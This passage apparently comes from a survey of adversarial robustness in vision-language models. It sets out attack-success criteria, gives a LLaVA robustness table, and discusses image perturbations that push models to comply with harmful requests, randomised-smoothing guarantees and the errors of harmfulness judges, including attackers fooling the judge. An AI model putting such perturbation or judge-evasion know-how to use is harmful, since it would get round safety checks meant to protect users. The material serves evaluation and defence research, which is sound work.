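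*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) avoids open-ended descriptions by asking the model whether a text matches a picture. The model must begin its reply with "[match]" or "[mismatch]", which restores a two-valued label, and the attack succeeds if the reply contains "[mismatch]". This is a change of prediction only if the model answered "[match]" for the unaltered pair, so that must be checked too.

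Other tasks have their own measures of success. *Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes a search task, where a targeted attack succeeds if the altered picture is the top result, or among the top five, for the attacker's chosen text. For a model that draws a box around a named object, the attacker picks a false box, and the attack succeeds if the overlap between the two boxes is more than half of the total area they cover.

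Shahgir and colleagues use a looser criterion for attacks that alter a picture to resemble a chosen target. The attacked model describes the altered picture and the target, and a language model scores how similar the descriptions are. By this measure, one existing attack succeeded on 61.6% of picture pairs without access to the internals of the attacked models. Better starting points raised the success rates of three attacks by 7 to 15 percentage points, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness here too.

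A graded score can replace a count of successes and failures. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, against attacks within the usual L-infinity ball. The versions differed in their vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. They scored captions with CIDEr, which is higher the more a caption's wording overlaps with captions that people wrote, and scored answers to questions by accuracy. The table shows averages over two caption datasets and four question datasets, with 500 pictures from each.

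| Vision encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, k = 8 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP, later trained against L-infinity attacks | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Image classifier trained against attacks on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Encoder trained against attacks on web pictures with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

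The encoder's robustness therefore carries over to a model that answers in text, though to very different degrees. Malik and colleagues attribute the last encoder's success to its training on pictures with text. Their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the ImageNet classifier was also smaller and was trained on far less data.

The results also depend on which correct answers the attack tries to suppress. The figures in the table come from an attack that uses several human-written captions or answers. A simpler attack that used only one left the last encoder with a caption score of 64.1 instead of 41.6. This difficulty doesn't arise with a classifier, which has only one correct label to attack.

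Malik and colleagues also paired altered pictures with harmful requests. Their robust models produced much less toxic text than the ordinary one, without any training for that purpose. This is encouraging evidence that robustness can extend to new kinds of output, but it provides little evidence about attackers whose changes fall outside the L-infinity ball.

### Judging whether a reply is harmful

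Calling a picture a dog is a mistake only if the picture shows something else, so an attacker who wants a wrong label must keep the original content. Limiting the L-infinity distance is a crude way to ensure this. Rando and colleagues point out that instructions for a crime are unacceptable whatever picture comes with them. An attacker seeking such a harmful reply therefore has no reason to stay near any original, which makes the problem similar to the "catastrophe" of Ziegler and colleagues.

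One can still ask whether small changes to a given picture make a model comply with a request that it would otherwise refuse. Seferis and colleagues answer this with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the verdicts. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all noisy copies would get the majority verdict, the vote can't change within a Euclidean distance of

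R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. They applied the method to LLaVA 1.6 with up to 10,000 noisy copies per request. For some requests the model complied so often that no guarantee of a harmless reply was possible.

The guarantee covers very little of the L-infinity ball. Even if all 10,000 copies got the same verdict, R would be about 1.6. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 336 by 336 colour picture by one level gives an L2 distance of about 2.3, which is larger than R.

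The judge can also be wrong. If it errs at the same rate ε in both directions and labels a share q of the replies harmless, the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 90% and ε = 5%, the true share is 94.4%, so the observed share is an underestimate. Seferis and colleagues prove that this holds for any ε below one half, as long as q is above one half. The result depends on the errors being symmetrical. If a judge passes 10% of harmful replies but never rejects a harmless one, an observed share of 90% corresponds to a true share of only 88.9%.

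Rando and colleagues describe further weaknesses. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is harmless. An attacker may be able to fool the judge as well as the model. A defence that filters replies with a similar judge can score almost perfectly, because the filter and the test miss the same failures.

Schwinn and colleagues add that companies may update the models used as judges, which makes results from different years hard to compare. They recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, on models that anyone can download, instead of combining copyright, fairness and toxicity in a single score. One reason to test copyright separately is that some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing existing text, so a model that reproduces it under attack may do the same without an attack.
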